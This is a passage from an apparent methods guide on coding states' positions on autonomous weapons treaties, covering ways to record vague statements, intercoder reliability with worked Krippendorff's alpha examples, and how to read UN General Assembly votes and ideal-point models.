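The fourth rule is the best if the codebook allows only one code. It separates China from governments that are ready to negotiate now and from those that reject a treaty, but it doesn't show how little China proposes to ban.

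### Germany and Belarus

In May 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed Germany among a dozen states that did not support negotiating new international law. That September, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas urged the General Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons". Officials then explained that Germany was not pursuing a ban for the time being. It wanted a political declaration with France "as a first step", according to the campaign's *UN head calls for a ban* (2018).

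The rule that coders should use what a government tells other governments doesn't settle this case, because Maas was speaking for Germany at the UN. Germany would be coded as supporting a ban if coders follow the most senior speaker, but a non-binding text if they follow the most recent explanation.

The two statements are compatible if Maas was describing a goal and the officials a first step. Human Rights Watch noted that two successive German coalition agreements had promised to work towards a ban on weapons that lack human control. France, Germany's partner, had rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018. Germany therefore had reason to talk of a ban, in line with the coalition agreements, while backing a declaration that suited France. This looks like strategic ambiguity, but the record would be the same if Maas had gone further than his ministry's officials intended.

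The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) no longer listed Germany among the opponents. The two lists alone can't show whether Germany's position changed, because the campaign had also changed the test, from states that "do not support" negotiations to states that had "expressed firm opposition". Belgium, Spain and Sweden disappeared from the list as well.

Belarus, which called itself "flexible" about a treaty in 2014, has said much less. In 2023 it was one of the five states that voted against the First Committee's resolution, alongside its ally Russia. Listing Belarus as opposed to a treaty from 2023 is defensible, but the evidence is thin. A government could reject the report on states' views that the resolution requested and still be flexible about a treaty. The vote also doesn't show that Belarus was insincere in 2014. It may have changed its mind by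 2023, or never had a firm view.

### Four ways to code vagueness

The simplest method is to add a category called "ambiguous", so the coder doesn't have to force China into "supports" or "opposes". However, this category groups all unclear answers together, even when the governments giving them have ruled out quite different things.

Coding each dimension separately, as in the codebook entry for Canada, avoids this problem. For Germany in late 2018, the goal is a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the form is a political declaration as a first step, and the scope is undeclared because neither statement defines "fully autonomous". Recording the statements in separate fields removes the apparent contradiction between Maas and the officials.

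When a government's position within a field is still vague, coders can record a range instead of a single point. For legal form, 0 could mean existing law and national measures only, 1 a non-binding text, and 2 a binding instrument. The lower end of the range is the furthest point the government has committed to accepting, and the upper end is the furthest point it has not ruled out.

In 2022, for example, China wrote that states "could consider following the example of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons". The same sentence refers to weapons with all five characteristics and mentions work on a legal instrument to prohibit them.

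| Part | Lower end | Upper end | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 0: existing law and national measures | 2: binding instrument | "Could consider" is not a commitment, but the model is a binding protocol |
| Weapons banned, if there is a ban | Those with all five characteristics | Any that are not always under human control | The paper leaves the weapons in between unclassified |
| Activities banned, if there is a ban | Use | Use, transfer, development and production | The sentence mentions prohibiting the weapons, without listing activities |

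If the 2018 reply to the campaign still holds, development and production drop out of the third range. A coder who narrows a range this way should cite the earlier document and its date.

China's range for legal form covers the whole scale, but it still distinguishes China from other governments. Russia's 2024 rejection of new restrictions puts both ends of its range at or near 0. New Zealand, which wants a binding instrument and accepts non-binding steps on the way, gets 2 at both ends. Canada gets 1 to 2 because it would support consensus principles and did not rule out a treaty. China's October 2025 statement would not change its range unless the coder thinks conditions are likely to become "mature".

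Ranges also produce two headline totals: the number of states whose lower end is 2 and the number whose upper end is 2. New Zealand counts toward both, China and Canada only toward the second, and Russia toward neither. Replacing a range with its midpoint would be a mistake. China's midpoint is 1, which would code it as supporting a non-binding text, although the sentence doesn't mention one.

The fourth method is a confidence grade, which records how well the evidence supports the code. A workable rule is "high" for a written national statement that addresses the question, "medium" for a spoken or second-hand one, and "low" for an inference from a vote or from silence. Confidence is separate from the width of the range. China's range for 2022 is wide with high confidence, because the written wording plainly leaves the matter open. If a coder reads the 2023 vote of Belarus as rejection of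 any new rules, the range is narrow, from 0 to 0, but confidence is low.

For most projects, the best combination is separate fields, each with a range and a confidence grade. The "ambiguous" category is a fallback for teams that can assign only one code per state.

### What party researchers measure

Political scientists have studied the same problem in election manifestos. In *Ideological Clarity in Multiparty Competition* (2016), Lo, Proksch and Slapin estimate both a party's position and how clearly its manifesto expresses it. They start from a model that infers positions from how often parties use particular terms or raise particular topics. Each position implies an expected count for every term or topic. The original model assumes that actual counts scatter around the expected ones to a fixed degree, but their version lets the scatter differ between parties. They treat parties with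 more scatter as more ambiguous.

Suppose we expect a right-wing manifesto to mention tax cuts 20 times and public services 5 times. A manifesto that mentions them 19 and 6 times fits a right-wing position well. One that mentions them 11 and 14 times fits no single position well, so it gets a higher ambiguity score.

In *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition* (2018), Bräuninger and Giger argue that a party has more reason to be ambiguous when its core supporters and the wider electorate want different things. The argument applies fairly well to diplomacy. In 2018, for example, Germany's coalition agreements promised work towards a ban, but one of its partners abroad rejected new law.

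Measuring positions by word counts works less well for diplomatic papers than for manifestos. Manifestos often run to tens of thousands of words, while China's 2016 paper has about 500 and its 2022 paper little more than a thousand. In texts this short, chance alone makes the estimates vary a lot. Diplomatic positions also often depend on small words. In the 2022 paper, the possible prohibition applies to systems with "all of the five characteristics". Changing "all" to "any" would extend it to every lethal weapon, since lethality is one of the five, but the word counts would hardly change.

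Counting words can also make a precise text look ambiguous. A treaty proposal that prohibits some weapons and regulates others uses the vocabulary of both camps, just as an evasive statement does. Pooling several years of a government's statements would solve the problem of length, but a government that changed its mind during that time would then look ambiguous.

Coders can follow this research by recording clarity separately from position. For texts this short, marking by hand which options each sentence leaves open will probably measure clarity better than counting words.

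### Strategy or muddle

A sceptic can object that outsiders cannot tell strategy from confusion, so calling a government "vague on purpose" is a guess about its motives. The evidence on China partly supports this objection. Kania suggested that China might want flexibility to develop such weapons while putting pressure on militaries in democracies, where public opinion matters more. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied Chinese official, military and academic sources. They identify strategic ambiguity as one of three principles in the domestic debate, meant to balance international cooperation against national security.

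But Chinese delegates interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) did not see the five-part definition as narrow, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay that quotes the study. Delegates have a reason to defend their own government's definition, so this is weak evidence of sincerity, but it is still a reason not to treat the strategic reading as settled. Kania herself thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons soon, because its command culture depends on central control. China may sincerely want to ban the weapons it describes, and may lose little by doing so.

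Coding a position as a range avoids the dispute over motive, because coders record only what a government has accepted and what it has ruled out. Two coders who disagree about whether China is being vague on purpose or is confused can still agree on a range of 0 to 2. To keep coders from using wide ranges to avoid difficult decisions, the codebook should require them to quote a passage for each limit they set, or list the documents they searched if they find no such passage.

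Motive still matters for prediction. A government that is undecided may give a clear answer once its ministries agree, while one that benefits from being vague will probably stay vague until doing so starts to harm its interests. A coder who has evidence of motive, such as interviews or internal documents, should enter it in a separate field and leave the range unchanged.

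## Measuring whether coders agree

Two coders can follow the same codebook and still disagree, for example over whether Canada is "open" to a treaty or undeclared. To find out how often this happens, researchers have two people code the same statements independently and compare their codes.

The obvious measure is the percentage of statements to which both coders gave the same code. It is misleading when most states fall into one category. In April 2025, Automated Decision Research's tracker counted 12 opponents of a treaty among 195 countries. A coder who read nothing and marked every country "not an opponent" would match the tracker on 183 of them, or 94%, but miss all 12 opponents.

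### Krippendorff's alpha, step by step

A better measure compares the coders' disagreement with what chance alone would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, and below 0 when they agree less often than that. For the person who read nothing, it is about −0.03. Cohen's kappa, for two coders, and Fleiss's kappa, for more than two, correct for chance in a similar way, but alpha also handles missing codes and ordered categories.

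Suppose two coders read ten invented statements and code each as support (S), oppose (O) or undeclared (U).

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | S | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | O | O |
| Coder B | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | S | O | U |

1. **Observed disagreement.** The coders differ on statements 5, 8 and 10, so observed disagreement is 3/10, or 0.30.
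2. **Expected disagreement.** Put all 20 codes in a bag: 10 S, 7 U and 3 O. They form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. The pairs that don't match number (10 × 7) + (10 × 3) + (7 × 3) = 121. Two codes drawn at random therefore differ with probability 121/190, or 0.637.
3. **Alpha.** 1 − 0.30/0.637 = 0.53.

The coders agree on 70% of the statements, but their disagreement is still about half of what chance would produce. Ten statements are also far too few for a real test. If both coders had chosen "oppose" for statement 10, that change alone would have raised alpha to 0.69.

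### Treating the categories as ordered

The calculation above counts every disagreement equally. If the categories form a scale from oppose through undeclared to support, confusing the two ends should count for more than confusing neighbours. Krippendorff's ordinal version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two categories. That distance is the total number of codes in the two categories and any category between them, minus half the number in the two categories alone. For oppose and undeclared, it is 3 + 7 − 5 = 5.

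| Pair of codes | Distance | Distance squared | Times the coders differed this way | Such pairs in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose, undeclared | 5 | 25 | 1 | 21 |
| Undeclared, support | 8.5 | 72.25 | 2 | 70 |
| Oppose, support | 13.5 | 182.25 | 0 | 30 |

The observed disagreement is now (25 + 2 × 72.25)/10 = 16.95. The expected disagreement is the average squared distance over all 190 pairs, which is 58.16. Alpha rises to 1 − 16.95/58.16 = 0.71 because the coders never confused support with opposition.

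The ordered alpha can also fall when the unordered alpha rises. Suppose both coders had chosen "undeclared" for statement 10, but one had chosen "support" and the other "oppose" for statement 5. They would then agree on 80% of the statements, and the unordered alpha would rise to 0.69. The ordered alpha would fall to 0.56 because one of the two remaining disagreements would be between support and oppose, the worst kind.

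The unordered version is right for these three codes because "undeclared" is not a midpoint between support and opposition. The ordered version suits real scales, such as the 0 to 2 scale for legal form, where a team would compute alpha separately for the lower and upper ends of the range. Treating "undeclared" as missing data would be a mistake, because all three disagreements in the example involve that code and dropping it would raise alpha to a perfect 1.

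### Thresholds and the case against them

By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. The slides for one university course, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 10 IAA III* (2025), treat agreement below 0.67 as too unreliable to use. The example's alpha is below that threshold when the categories are treated as unordered (0.53) and above it when they are treated as ordered (0.71), so a team should choose between the two before it sees the results.

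Some critics object to alpha's correction for chance. If two coders call 99 of 100 statements undeclared and differ on whether the last one expresses support, they agree 99% of the time, yet alpha is 0. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* attributes such paradoxes to the assumption that coders guess deliberately and as much as possible, when real coders guess seldom and reluctantly. The objection has force, but a zero is defensible in this example because the coders never agreed on a supporter, so the test gives no evidence that they can recognise one. Adding statements of the rare kinds to the test sample would help more than switching to another coefficient.

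Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to using any agreement threshold. Researchers typically improve their categories until agreement reaches 70 to 80%, then ignore the remaining disagreements. But agreement sets only an upper limit on coders' accuracy. If two coders agree on 70% of documents, their average accuracy is at most 85%, and it could be far lower if they make the same mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of documents are actually in the first category. One coder is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, and averaging their estimates of that share gives 64%.

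### What tests of human coders found

The best evidence on human coders comes from party manifestos. The Comparative Manifesto Project has coded nearly 4,000 of them, sentence by sentence, into 56 categories. Almost every manifesto had only one coder, so the published data could not show how much the results depended on who did the coding.

*Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2011) compares trained coders' work on sample texts with the manifesto project's master version. *Issues and Challenges in Estimating Political Preferences from Text* (Benoit, 2009) reports that seventeen coders coded a British manifesto from 1983 and twelve coded a New Zealand manifesto from 1972. The researchers divided the texts into units in advance and dropped the worst set of results, and both choices made the coders look more reliable.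 Even so, Mikhaylov and colleagues called misclassification "a serious and systemic problem" and recommended a much simpler set of categories.

The errors could move a party a long way on the project's left-right index, which subtracts the percentage of left-wing units from the percentage of right-wing ones. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit 2011), presents test results in which the master coding gave 25.2, clearly on the right, and the median test coder gave 5.96, close to the centre.

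However, the master version was one expert's reading, so some of the gap may be that expert's error. McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, defend the data as robust and valid across many applications. They argue that one earlier estimate of its random error made the data look much too reliable and another made it look not reliable enough.

Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, tried a simpler scheme on the 18,263 sentences of 18 British manifestos. Readers decided whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then placed it on a five-point scale. Six experts, all political scientists or graduate students, read the 5,444 sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos and were unanimous about the policy area of only 35% of them. The article also reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.93 for policy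 area, but with six coders and three categories, a kappa that high would require unanimity on at least 86% of sentences. The two figures can't describe the same judgements, and the article's table of counts supports the 35%. Kappa was 0.56 for whether a sentence leaned left, right or neither way, and 0.41 for the full five-point scale.

The researchers then paid 1,488 online workers in 49 countries for 215,107 judgements of the same sentences. Workers had to label eight of ten test sentences correctly to start, and lost the job if their accuracy on further hidden tests fell below 80%. The crowd's estimates for whole manifestos closely matched the experts', and both sets of estimates showed Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. Most of the gain in precision came from the first five judgements per sentence, but it took about 15 workers to match the expert panel's precision.

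This result is less encouraging for a tracker, because manifestos are much longer than the passages a tracker codes. A manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, so five judgements per sentence give about 5,000 estimates, and their random errors largely cancel out. The code for Canada's 2024 submission depends on one passage, so there are far fewer judgements to offset an error. Benoit and colleagues expect shorter documents to need more judgements per sentence.

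Their second test, which is closer to diplomacy, had crowd workers in six languages code translations of 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies. The results correlated at 0.92 or higher between languages, and the scores correctly predicted how every speaker voted. So a team could probably divide UN statements among coders who read different languages. But these speakers were about to vote on a specific proposal, so they had less reason to be vague than a delegation in Geneva does.

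### How coding errors reach the results

In a hypothetical group of 200 states, 60 support a treaty, 20 oppose it and 120 are undeclared. A coder classifies every supporter and opponent correctly but codes a random 10% of the undeclared states as supporters. This adds 12 states to the count of supporters, raising it from 60 to 72. The 10% error among undeclared states inflates the count of supporters by 20% because there are twice as many undeclared states as supporters.

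This coder would pass an agreement test despite the mistakes. The coder would agree with a colleague who made no mistakes on 188 of the 200 states, and alpha would be 0.89, well above the usual threshold.

Errors in the other direction only partly cancel these. If the coder also filed 10% of true supporters as undeclared, the total would fall by six states to 66.

The same mistakes weaken a regression, which estimates how strongly one thing predicts another. Suppose a forecaster leaves out the opponents and tests whether coded support predicts joining a treaty later. Of the 60 actual supporters, 54 join (90%), as do 30 of the 120 undeclared states (25%). With correct codes, the regression coefficient is the gap between these rates, 65 percentage points. The 12 states wrongly coded as supporters join at the undeclared rate of 25%, so three of them join.

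| | Correct codes | With the errors |
|---|---|---|
| States coded as supporters | 60 | 72 |
| Share of these that join | 54/60 = 90% | 57/72 = 79% |
| Share of undeclared states that join | 30/120 = 25% | 27/108 = 25% |
| Regression coefficient | 65 points | 54 points |

The coefficient shrinks by a sixth, which is the share of false supporters among the 72. The forecaster would conclude that public statements predict behaviour less well than they do. If support were instead the outcome to explain, estimated differences in support would shrink by a tenth, so a true gap of 30 points between two regions would appear as 27. The regression's standard errors do not reflect this shrinkage, because they are calculated as if the codes were correct.

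These calculations assume that chance decides which states the coder gets wrong. Errors that favour one side can also create patterns that don't exist.

A researcher who knows the error rate can correct the total. Here the coder left 108 states as undeclared, which is 90% of the true number, so the true number is 108/0.9 = 120 and the coder wrongly counted the other 12 as supporters. Grimmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to turn coders' disagreements into a range for each category's true share. But the correction doesn't identify the 12 states, so it can't fix the list for a diplomat who needs to know whom to approach.

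### What position datasets report

A search of the research literature found no dataset of government positions on autonomous weapons, or on AI more broadly, that reports a figure for agreement between coders. Trackers may double-code their entries without reporting it, but users shouldn't assume that they do.

The closest example in AI governance is *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which classifies oversight bodies in six countries by their legal powers. As a check, three separate runs of a language model repeated the coding. Their average Fleiss's kappa was 0.82, but kappa for one of the powers, compellability, was only 0.24. The runs matched the original human coding exactly in only 53% of cases, so they agreed with one another much more than with the human coders.

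*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) is a better model for coding government statements. It codes what states said at Antarctic Treaty meetings as disagreement, support, neutral or unclear, and reports raw agreement and Cohen's kappa separately for who was speaking and what stance they took. A tracker could also report these separately, because crediting a group statement to the wrong states is a different error from misreading it.

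### Good practice

Two people should code every statement independently. Large text projects usually double-code only a sample, but a yearly tracker of the 193 UN members is often small enough to double-code in full. If agreement is poor, the team should revise the codebook and test it on new statements, since the coders will remember the old ones. The team should calculate alpha separately for each field, because coders can agree on "forum" and still disagree on "form".

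Coders should not know which state is speaking, because the name may change how they read a statement. "When the conditions are mature" may sound like a refusal from China and a promise from New Zealand. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested for this bias in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017). They gave ten coders 200 manifesto statements on immigration with randomly assigned party labels. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if it was labeled as the Greens', and less likely to call it anti-immigration if it was labeled as a radical right party's. The labels of mainstream parties had no effect. The results also suggest that coders rely on labels most when a statement is ambiguous, and those are the statements for which a tracker most needs an independent reading.

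Removing names seems to reduce accuracy only slightly with long texts. When the experts in the crowd-coding study recoded their sentences in random order, without knowing the source, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.98. Diplomatic texts are harder to disguise, since anyone who has followed the talks will recognise China's five characteristics. Some statements also make sense only alongside earlier ones. A team can handle this by coding each statement blind first, then restoring the names when it combines statements into a code for the state.

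A third person should settle each disagreement between coders and write down the reason, which can then become a rule in the codebook. The team must calculate alpha from the original codes, because this adjudication removes the disagreement that alpha measures.

The dataset should include both coders' original codes alongside the final code. Users can then recalculate alpha, see which states were hard to code and check whether their own results hold if the disputed cases are coded the other way. Headline totals can also briefly note the disputed cases, as in "72 supporters, 9 of them disputed".

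## What votes and signatures reveal

Two coders will almost never disagree about how a delegate voted, because the delegate has already chosen a category by pressing a button. Vote coding is therefore almost perfectly reliable, but it is less valid as a measure of a government's position, because a delegate who votes "no" may object to the policy, the wording, the cost or the country that wrote the text. A signature on a summit declaration is just as easy to record but often harder to interpret.

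### Yes, no, abstain or absent

A state can vote yes, vote no, abstain or not vote at all. An abstention is a choice, and coders usually place it between yes and no. A missing vote may mean that the delegate was in another meeting, that the government wanted to avoid taking sides, or that the state had lost its vote by falling two years behind with its UN dues. The right default is to treat absences as missing data rather than as abstentions, as *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) does in its analysis of votes from 80 General Assembly sessions.

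Some absences are mistakes. After one Second Committee vote in 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had intended to vote yes, according to the committee's official list of decisions (UN, 2025). Such corrections do not change the official totals, so a coder who copies only the totals will miss them. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, note that meeting records have included them since 1954, often as footnotes.

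The UN publishes each state's vote only if someone asks for a recorded vote beforehand, and the General Assembly adopts most resolutions without any vote. It adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, as 王 (2026) reported in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*, so a coder should not enter 193 yes votes for it.

When a resolution is adopted without a vote, the record reveals little about which governments disagree with it. The First Committee adopted a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms this way every year from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026 the committee voted on it and adopted it by 178 to 1, with only the United States against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The earlier records don't show whether the United States had disliked the text all along or changed its mind. Argentina has made its disagreement even harder to trace. According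 to a UN transcript, it dissociated itself in the Second Committee from every paragraph that did not fit its foreign policy, and promised to list those paragraphs in a note to the chair.

Leaving out texts adopted without a vote, by contrast, makes governments look further apart than they are, because only the disputed texts remain. Fjelstul and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding the consensus texts substantially changed the apparent similarity between pairs of states.

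### The votes on autonomous weapons

The First Committee votes on a draft in October or November, and the full Assembly (the plenary) votes on it again some weeks later. All 193 UN members belong to both, so the two votes measure nearly the same thing.

The committee totals below for 2023 and 2024 appear in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) gives the plenary total for 2023, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the one for 2025. For October 2026, the table gives only the votes in favour.

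| Vote | Yes | No | Abstain | Did not vote | Yes as a share of states taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 93% |
| Plenary, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 | 91% |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 | 91% |
| Plenary, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 90% |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 | 92% |
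| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 93% |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | – | – | – | – |

The number of yes votes varies by as much as 14, mostly because attendance varies, but their share hardly changes. Between November and December 2023 the resolution lost 12 yes votes, while the number of states that did not vote rose by ten. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, compares the 166 yes votes of December 2024 with the 152 of a year earlier. That difference overstates the growth in support, because 164 states had already voted yes in November 2023. The post also names five states that recorded a yes after the 2024 committee stage: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. They had most likely simply missed the committee vote.

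If a state took part in only one of the two votes, a coder can count that vote for the year. If the state voted differently the second time, the plenary vote should take precedence, and the coder should note the change.

The totals also hide movement in both directions. Computer Weekly names the states that opposed the 2023 draft or abstained in committee, and *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States and Germany voted for it. The next table compares that vote with the December 2025 plenary vote. Both lists name only the states that opposed or abstained, so for some states the coder can't tell a yes vote from an absence without checking the full roll call.

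| State | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No |
| Israel, North Korea | Abstain | No |
| Burundi | Yes or absent | No |
| Belarus, Russia | No | No |
| India, Mali, Niger | No | Yes or absent |
| Syria, United Arab Emirates | Abstain | Yes or absent |
| Argentina, Nicaragua, Poland | Yes or absent | Abstain |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstain | Abstain |

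The American switch matters most, and the change of administration in January 2025 explains it better than the changes in the resolution do. The resolution had become more demanding, since the 2023 text requested a report and the 2025 text referred to future negotiations. A government could accept the first and reject the second without changing its position. But almost no other government turned against the stronger text, and in December 2025 the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI that did little more than convene informal exchanges in Geneva.

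The new US administration has opposed UN texts on so many subjects that its no votes are weaker evidence of its position on any one of them, including AI. According to the transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the US delegation said in November 2025 that its votes partly reflected a wish to make the UN more efficient, and it gave cost as its reason for opposing a group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament.

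### Votes on single paragraphs

Any state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, and these votes often show what a government objects to. In December 2025 the plenary voted on 11 paragraphs of the autonomous weapons resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists the results. One paragraph affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons. It passed by 147 to 0, with 9 abstentions, so none of the six governments that rejected the whole resolution voted against this paragraph. The third operative paragraph met the most resistance, with 5 votes against and 14 abstentions.

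Fewer states may take part in the vote on a paragraph than in the vote on the whole text, so a lower yes total for the paragraph is not a sign of lower support. Only 156 states took part in the vote on the international law paragraph, compared with 177 in the vote on the whole text, probably because small delegations skip votes on single paragraphs.

Sometimes a paragraph vote is the only sign of a dispute. In 2025 the plenary voted 143 to 1, with 22 abstentions, on one paragraph of a text on helping states to curb the trafficking of small arms, and then adopted the whole text without a vote. Researchers who rely on ready-made data will often miss such cases. The May 2021 version of the standard dataset, which Fjelstul and colleagues examined, contained no paragraph votes for 2013–2015 or 2018–2020.

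Even official sources need checking. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN library's catalogue entry for the resolution, lists Russia and China as additional sponsors, although Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The entry cites the record of a different meeting, so the list probably belongs to another text. For the committee vote on military AI in November 2025, Reaching Critical Will gives 163 votes in favour, while Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 166. Coders can settle such differences with the Secretariat's own list, the UN's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which also records how delegations later said they had meant to vote.

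### Why a yes is not support for a treaty

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons while holding that existing law is sufficient. European votes need the same care. Britain, France and Germany neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained on it, but all three resisted being bound at the Geneva conference in November 2026, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a summary of a Guardian report. The Lieber Institute had listed France and Germany among the governments that want a treaty. They may want one eventually, but a coder could not have predicted from their votes in New York what they would accept in Geneva.

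Explanations of vote can reveal differences and similarities between governments that the votes hide. In the plenary, states adopted a Mexican resolution of 2025 on AI in nuclear command systems, which called for humans to keep control of those systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Egypt and Switzerland both voted yes. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition. Switzerland praised Mexico for balancing the text, but thought it should have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, although its concern was close to Switzerland's, since it also wanted a balance between risks and opportunities. A code based on the vote alone would group Switzerland with Egypt and separate it from Japan.

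The nine votes against Mexico's text are also easy to misread. Three came from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had told the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Whatever their reasons for rejecting the text, "opposes human control" would be the wrong code for all three.

Governments that reject or abstain on a text rarely agree on why. Before the committee voted on military AI in November 2025, three of them explained themselves, as the transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025) shows:

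- **Russia (no)** called "responsible use" a purely Western concept, objected to applying human rights law to military AI, and doubted that the proposed exchanges were worth their cost.
- **Belarus (abstain)** wanted clearer definitions, and preferred to discuss the subject in the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission.
- **Iran (abstain)** thought it premature to claim that international humanitarian law fully applies to AI, and feared that a few countries would monopolise the technology.

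Russia and Iran both dispute how far existing law applies to military AI. Russia also objects to the cost, while Belarus mostly discusses the forum. A codebook with separate fields puts these reasons in different rows.

Speech-recognition software produces such transcripts, so coders should check the wording. This one has Russia discussing "AI based Western systems", which is almost certainly an error for "weapon systems".

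### The ideal-point model

Most states don't explain most of their votes, and reading the explanations that exist is slow. Political scientists therefore often combine thousands of votes into a single number per state, called an ideal point. The standard method comes from Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*. Their scale runs from opposing to supporting what they call the US-led liberal order. The original estimates cover 1946 to 2012.

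Chupilkin restates the model in one line. A state's inclination to vote yes on a resolution is

Z = β × θ + ε

θ is the state's ideal point in that year. β is the resolution's discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the resolution separates states along the scale. Its sign shows whether states at the high or low end of the scale tend to favour the text. ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and covers everything else that affects the vote, such as a disliked phrase or a favour owed to the sponsor. Each resolution also has two cutpoints. The state votes no if Z is below the lower one, votes yes if Z is above the upper one, and abstains if Z is in between. A computer estimates all these quantities together from the voting record.

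An invented resolution that divides states has β = 1.5 and cutpoints at −1.5 and −0.5. For a state at θ = −1, β × θ is −1.5, which equals the lower cutpoint, so the state has a 50% chance of voting no. A second invented resolution, which is nearly unanimous, has β = 0.2 and cutpoints at −2 and −1.5.

| State's ideal point | Divisive text: no / abstain / yes | Near-unanimous text: no / abstain / yes |
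|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% / 34% / 16% | 4% / 6% / 90% |
| 0 | 7% / 24% / 69% | 2% / 4% / 93% |
| +1 | 0% / 2% / 98% | 1% / 3% / 96% |

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking a state is equally likely to hold any of the three positions. If the state votes yes on the divisive text, the probabilities become 9% for −1, 38% for 0 and 53% for +1. If it votes yes on the near-unanimous text, each probability stays between 32% and 34%. About 32 yes votes on texts like the near-unanimous one would separate −1 from +1 as well as one yes vote on a text like the divisive one. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012), which applies a related method to the US Congress, makes the same point about bills that nearly everyone votes for whatever their views.

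Comparing votes across years is harder because a state may vote differently when the agenda changes. Bailey and colleagues use resolutions that return year after year. If the text stays the same, the resolution keeps the same β and cutpoints in the model, so a state that goes from abstaining to voting yes must have changed its position. The model also assumes that a state's position this year is probably close to last year's.

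Autonomous weapons resolutions have had almost the same title since 2023, but their content has changed. A researcher who treats them as one repeated text will attribute the whole switch in the American vote to a change in the US position. Treating each year's text as new allows the model to attribute part of the switch to changes in wording. This is safer here, although it discards the link between years.

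Counting how often two voters agree is simpler than estimating ideal points, but it can mislead. Chupilkin gave four large language models the texts of 5,555 resolutions and asked each to support, oppose or abstain. Three supported most of the texts. On votes since 2001, these three agreed most often with China among the Security Council's permanent members, largely because China also votes yes very often. The ideal-point method, which gives more weight to divisive texts, put them closest to Russia.

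### Why a handful of AI votes is not enough

Ideal points are hard to estimate from AI votes alone because there are so few such votes. The table below gives a rough calculation for a state near the middle of the scale, using the two invented resolutions above. The calculation assumes that states' positions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Votes available | 90% error band around the estimate |
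|---|---|
| None | ±1.64 |
| 5 near-unanimous votes | ±1.60 |
| 5 divisive votes | ±0.58 |
| 80 divisive votes | ±0.15 |

Five votes like those on autonomous weapons would barely narrow the estimate of a state's position. Even five divisive votes leave an uncertainty band more than one unit wide, which is enough to mix up states that the first invented resolution separates clearly. In an extreme case, the archive has 71 Soviet votes and one Russian vote for the 1991 session. Chupilkin used the Soviet series for that year because a position estimated from one vote would have looked like a sudden change in policy.

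A government often decides on a text as a package, so its votes on individual paragraphs are not independent pieces of evidence. In 2025 the First Committee held 25 paragraph votes across the autonomous weapons and military AI texts. Belarus announced that it would abstain on the military AI text and on every paragraph put to a vote. Counting each abstention separately would make the error band much narrower than it should be.

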